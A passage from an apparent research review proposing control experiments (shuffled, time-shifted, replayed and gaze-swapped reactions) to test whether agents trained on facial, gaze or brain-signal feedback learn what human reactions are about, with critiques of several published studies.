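The average reaction is zero in both columns, so a learner that uses only the average learns the same thing from each. With the real reactions, a learner that credits particular actions gives the plate an average of 0.5 and the cup an average of $-0.5$. After the shuffle, both averages are zero, so it no longer prefers the plate.

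One shuffle isn't enough, because some shuffles favour the plate by luck. There are

$$\frac{8!}{2!\,2!\,4!}=420$$

different ways to arrange two smiles, two frowns and four blank faces over eight steps. The plate comes out ahead in 132 of them, or 31 per cent. In 36 of them, or 8.6 per cent, it comes out ahead by as much as it did in the real session.

A permutation test compares the real result with the results of many shuffles. By this test, one session of eight steps is only weak evidence that the person preferred the plate. If a second session gave an equally clear result, the chance of both happening by luck would be about 0.7 per cent.

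Li and colleagues ran a similar control by training an agent on random signs, but these were equally likely to be positive or negative, so they didn't keep the average the same. In the group with both instructions and a leaderboard, about 58 per cent of the real key presses seem to have been positive, which gives an average of $0.58-0.42=0.16$ instead of zero. This was also the only group in which the predicted signs clearly beat the random ones. The higher average may have made little difference, since the agent compared only immediate feedback, but shuffling the predicted signs would have ruled it out as an explanation.

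Shuffling a whole session can also give a misleading result if people's expressions change over time. Suppose someone smiles for the first half of a session because the experience is new, and the robot happens to be offering plates during that time. A learner would come to prefer plates, and the preference would disappear after a shuffle, even though the smiles were never about plates. In the photography sessions that Candon and colleagues recorded, reactions followed one trend over the whole session and another within each group of four actions. Swapping reactions between actions at the same position in neighbouring groups would largely preserve both trends.

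Researchers could try this on the existing recordings, which also include the robot's actions, without recruiting anyone.

### Shifting the reactions in time

A smile lasts for many frames of video, so shuffling single frames would produce a flickering face unlike anything in the training data, and a system would fail for that reason alone. Moving the whole recording a minute earlier or later leaves each smile intact but breaks its link to the robot's actions.

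This control would be particularly useful for the blood-flow recordings by Santaniello and colleagues. They cut the signal into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, starting a new one every 1 to 2 seconds, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. Unless they kept neighbouring windows together in either the training or the test data, a model could score well by recognising test windows that were nearly identical to training windows.

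One pattern in the paper's results would fit this explanation. Models that predicted how far the agent's actions were from good ones explained about 80 per cent of the variation when trained on other data from the same people. For new people, they explained about 1 per cent in the one condition for which the paper reports a figure. Differences in how people's brains respond could also produce this drop. But if the models still did well with time-shifted labels, they would have to be relying on something other than reactions to the agent.

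### Replaying another session

In a replay test, one agent learns from reactions that a person had while watching another agent. Psychologists call the two learners yoked. The reactions keep their natural length and any drift over the session, and the experimenter can choose a session with the same average reaction.

A replay can still contain useful information if both agents behave alike. Two beginners may both make mistakes in the first minute and improve in the second, so frowns at one would match the other's mistakes fairly well. The two sessions should therefore have good and bad actions at different times.

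The two studies of brain signals and a simulated robot arm used something like a replay in their main condition. Both took their recordings from a public dataset of 12 people who watched a different robot and never saw the simulated arm. The arm's rewards therefore depended on how the software matched old brain responses to new movements, and neither paper explains how it did this.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* describes the recordings as "streamed sequentially", which could mean either of two things. The software may have chosen a recorded response to an error whenever the arm made a mistake, in which case the designers had already decided what counted as a mistake and the brain signals only added noise. Or it may have played the recordings in their original order, in which case the rewards had no connection with the arm's movements.

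The arm improved when it learned from brain signals. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of late attempts with brain signals, 54 per cent with dense rewards and none with sparse rewards. In the later study, the success rate was 37 per cent with the best weight on the brain signals and 22 per cent with sparse rewards alone, but only 14 per cent with the highest weight.

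The earlier study set the brain reward to $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the person saw an error. This is never negative, so the arm received a bonus at almost every step whatever it did. The later study used $0.5-p$, which can be negative. Neither paper reports a comparison with a constant bonus or with the same rewards in shuffled order. Without such a comparison, the results show that adding the signal helped the arm learn, but they don't show that the arm learned which of its movements people thought were wrong.

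### Moving the gaze

To test whether a system uses gaze to find the referent, an experimenter has to change which object the person appears to be looking at without changing their expression. Asking someone to frown again while looking at the plate would produce a slightly different frown. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the original recording and swapping the cup and the plate in the robot's view of the table. The face stays the same, but the person now appears to be looking at the other object.

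The experimenter needs smiles as well as frowns, because a system might simply prefer whatever people look at. The four combinations separate this shortcut from both of the main readings:

| Reaction | General reading | Follows gaze alone | Object-directed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile at the cup | Either | Cup | Cup |
| Frown at the cup | Either | Cup | Plate |
| Smile at the plate | Either | Plate | Plate |
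| Frown at the plate | Either | Plate | Cup |

Some systems would fail this test because of how they are built. Cui and colleagues' reaction mapping does not take eye direction as an input, so swapping the objects would not change its estimate.

### Waiting for a neutral face

A robot may avoid the cup only while the person is frowning. To find out whether it has learned anything about the cup, the experimenter can stop the learning, wait until the face is neutral and then offer the choice. The face-valuing agent, which stores nothing about individual objects, would then have no basis for choosing.

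The wait has to be longer than any delay in the signal, which is several seconds for blood flow. In Santaniello and colleagues' recordings, bad play continued until the attempt ended, so a classifier could score well by detecting that the person was still in a bad state. Testing the first few seconds after the agent starts playing well again would reveal more, because a classifier that detects the lingering state would keep labeling the play as bad.

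### Changing the person

Testing a system on a new person can show whether it can read an unfamiliar face or brain at all. Santaniello and colleagues' classifiers for telling good play from bad had F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.54 on people they had not trained on, where guessing would score 0.50. After training on a fifth of the new person's data, they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Classifiers trained and tested on one person averaged 0.79, but none of these worked on anyone else.

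The second test is whether the system applies a value it learned from one person's reaction when it serves someone else. If the first person frowned at the cup and a second person now asks for a drink, a robot that took the frown as a matter of taste has no reason to avoid the cup. A robot that took the frown to mean that the cup leaks should avoid it for both people. This test is informative only if the robot has already passed the choice test, because a robot with no preference between the cup and the plate has no preference to apply to the second person.

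### What the main systems leave open

Designers gave most of the systems at least part of the answer to what a reaction was about:

| System | Signal | Supplied by the designers | Inferred by the system | Comparison | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-trained Mario agent, Li and colleagues | Face | When each reaction happened | Whether it was positive | Random and perfect signs | Effect of the average |
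| Taxi, Cui and colleagues | Face and head | Time and type of each hit | Value of each type | Random ranking and random policy | Object, or the driving that led to it |
| Robot arm, *Aligning Humans and Robots* | Brain's electrical activity | Link between recordings and movements | Probability of an error | Sparse and dense rewards | Whether any extra reward would help |
| Play classifier, Santaniello and colleagues | Blood flow in the brain | When play became bad | Good or bad stretch | Guessing and new people | Single action, or a lingering state |
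| Face valuing, Veeriah and colleagues | Face | Grips to choose from | When to go ahead | Agent that saw the object but not the face | Approval of the grip, or any good mood |
| Leonardo, Thomaz and colleagues | Face, voice and gaze | Rule for counting looks | Object with the most votes | Demonstration | Object, or an action involving it |
| COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues | Deliberate rewards | Delay and length of the stretch | Changes to the policy | TAMER | Which action in the stretch |
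| Sketching program | Face | Drawing on the screen | Which drawings please people | Original program | Which part of the drawing |
| Picture rating, Feng and colleagues | Face | Picture on the screen | Which picture is better | Guessing and other scoring models | Bad drawing, or a mismatch with the request |
| Text-message learner, Sumers and colleagues | Words | List of features | Features that a remark targets | Other learners and people | Which object earned general praise |

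Most of these comparisons can show that the reactions helped, which is what the researchers usually wanted to know, but not what the system took the reactions to be about. Sumers and colleagues come closest to showing this, because their learner arrived at different values after a remark about squares than after a remark about circles, although the words in the remarks already indicated much of what each reaction was about.

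### A small experiment that could decide

For a face-trained agent, one experiment could combine the choice, the moved gaze and the neutral face. A screen shows a viewer two unfamiliar objects, one on each side. Then one object wins or loses the viewer two dollars. The viewer can see the amount, but the agent sees only the objects and the viewer's face and eyes. The agent has already learned its reaction mapping from other people. The researchers randomly choose which side's object affects the money and whether the viewer wins or loses.

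One copy of the agent learns from the original recording, and a second copy learns from the same recording with the two objects swapped in its view. Each copy then sees a neutral face and chooses one of the objects for the viewer. The correct choice is the object the viewer appeared to be looking at after a win, or the other object after a loss. The agent passes with that viewer if both copies choose correctly.

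If the agent makes the general reading and both copies choose at random, it will pass a quarter of the time. But an agent that always preferred the object on the left during learning would pass half the time, as would one that followed the viewer's eyes and ignored the expression. No rule that ignores either the eyes or the expression can pass more than half the time on average, so the agent has to do better than that to show an object-directed reading.

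The number of viewers depends on how well the agent reads faces and eyes. Suppose it judges the expression correctly with probability $v$ and the side the viewer is reacting to with probability $g$. Its choice is right if both judgements are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

$$vg+(1-v)(1-g)$$

Li and colleagues' control group suggests $v=0.66$. Zuo and colleagues' results with gaze glasses suggest $g=0.93$, although they tested people who were giving instructions. If the two kinds of error are independent, the choice is right about 64 per cent of the time. Both copies make the same errors because they get the same recording, so the agent should also pass with about 64 per cent of viewers.

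With 100 viewers and one reaction each, the agent would need to pass with at least 59 of them. An agent with a true pass rate of one half would do so about 4 per cent of the time, and one with a pass rate of 64 per cent would do so about 86 per cent of the time. If a webcam identified the correct side only 80 per cent of the time, the expected pass rate would fall to about 60 per cent, and the experiment would need roughly 200 viewers for the same chance of success.

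Using five reactions per viewer could reduce the number of viewers needed. If the errors were independent across reactions, a majority of the five would be right about 75 per cent of the time, and 30 viewers would be enough. But some people's faces may be consistently hard to read, in which case more reactions from the same viewer would add little. The chance of detecting an object-directed reading with 30 viewers could then be as low as 45 per cent, so 100 viewers would be safer.

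The researchers should also report how often the mapping correctly distinguished wins from losses. If the mapping was accurate but the agent passed no more than half the time, the agent had detected the feeling without linking it to the right object. If the mapping could not distinguish wins from losses, the agent's failure would show only that it couldn't read these faces.
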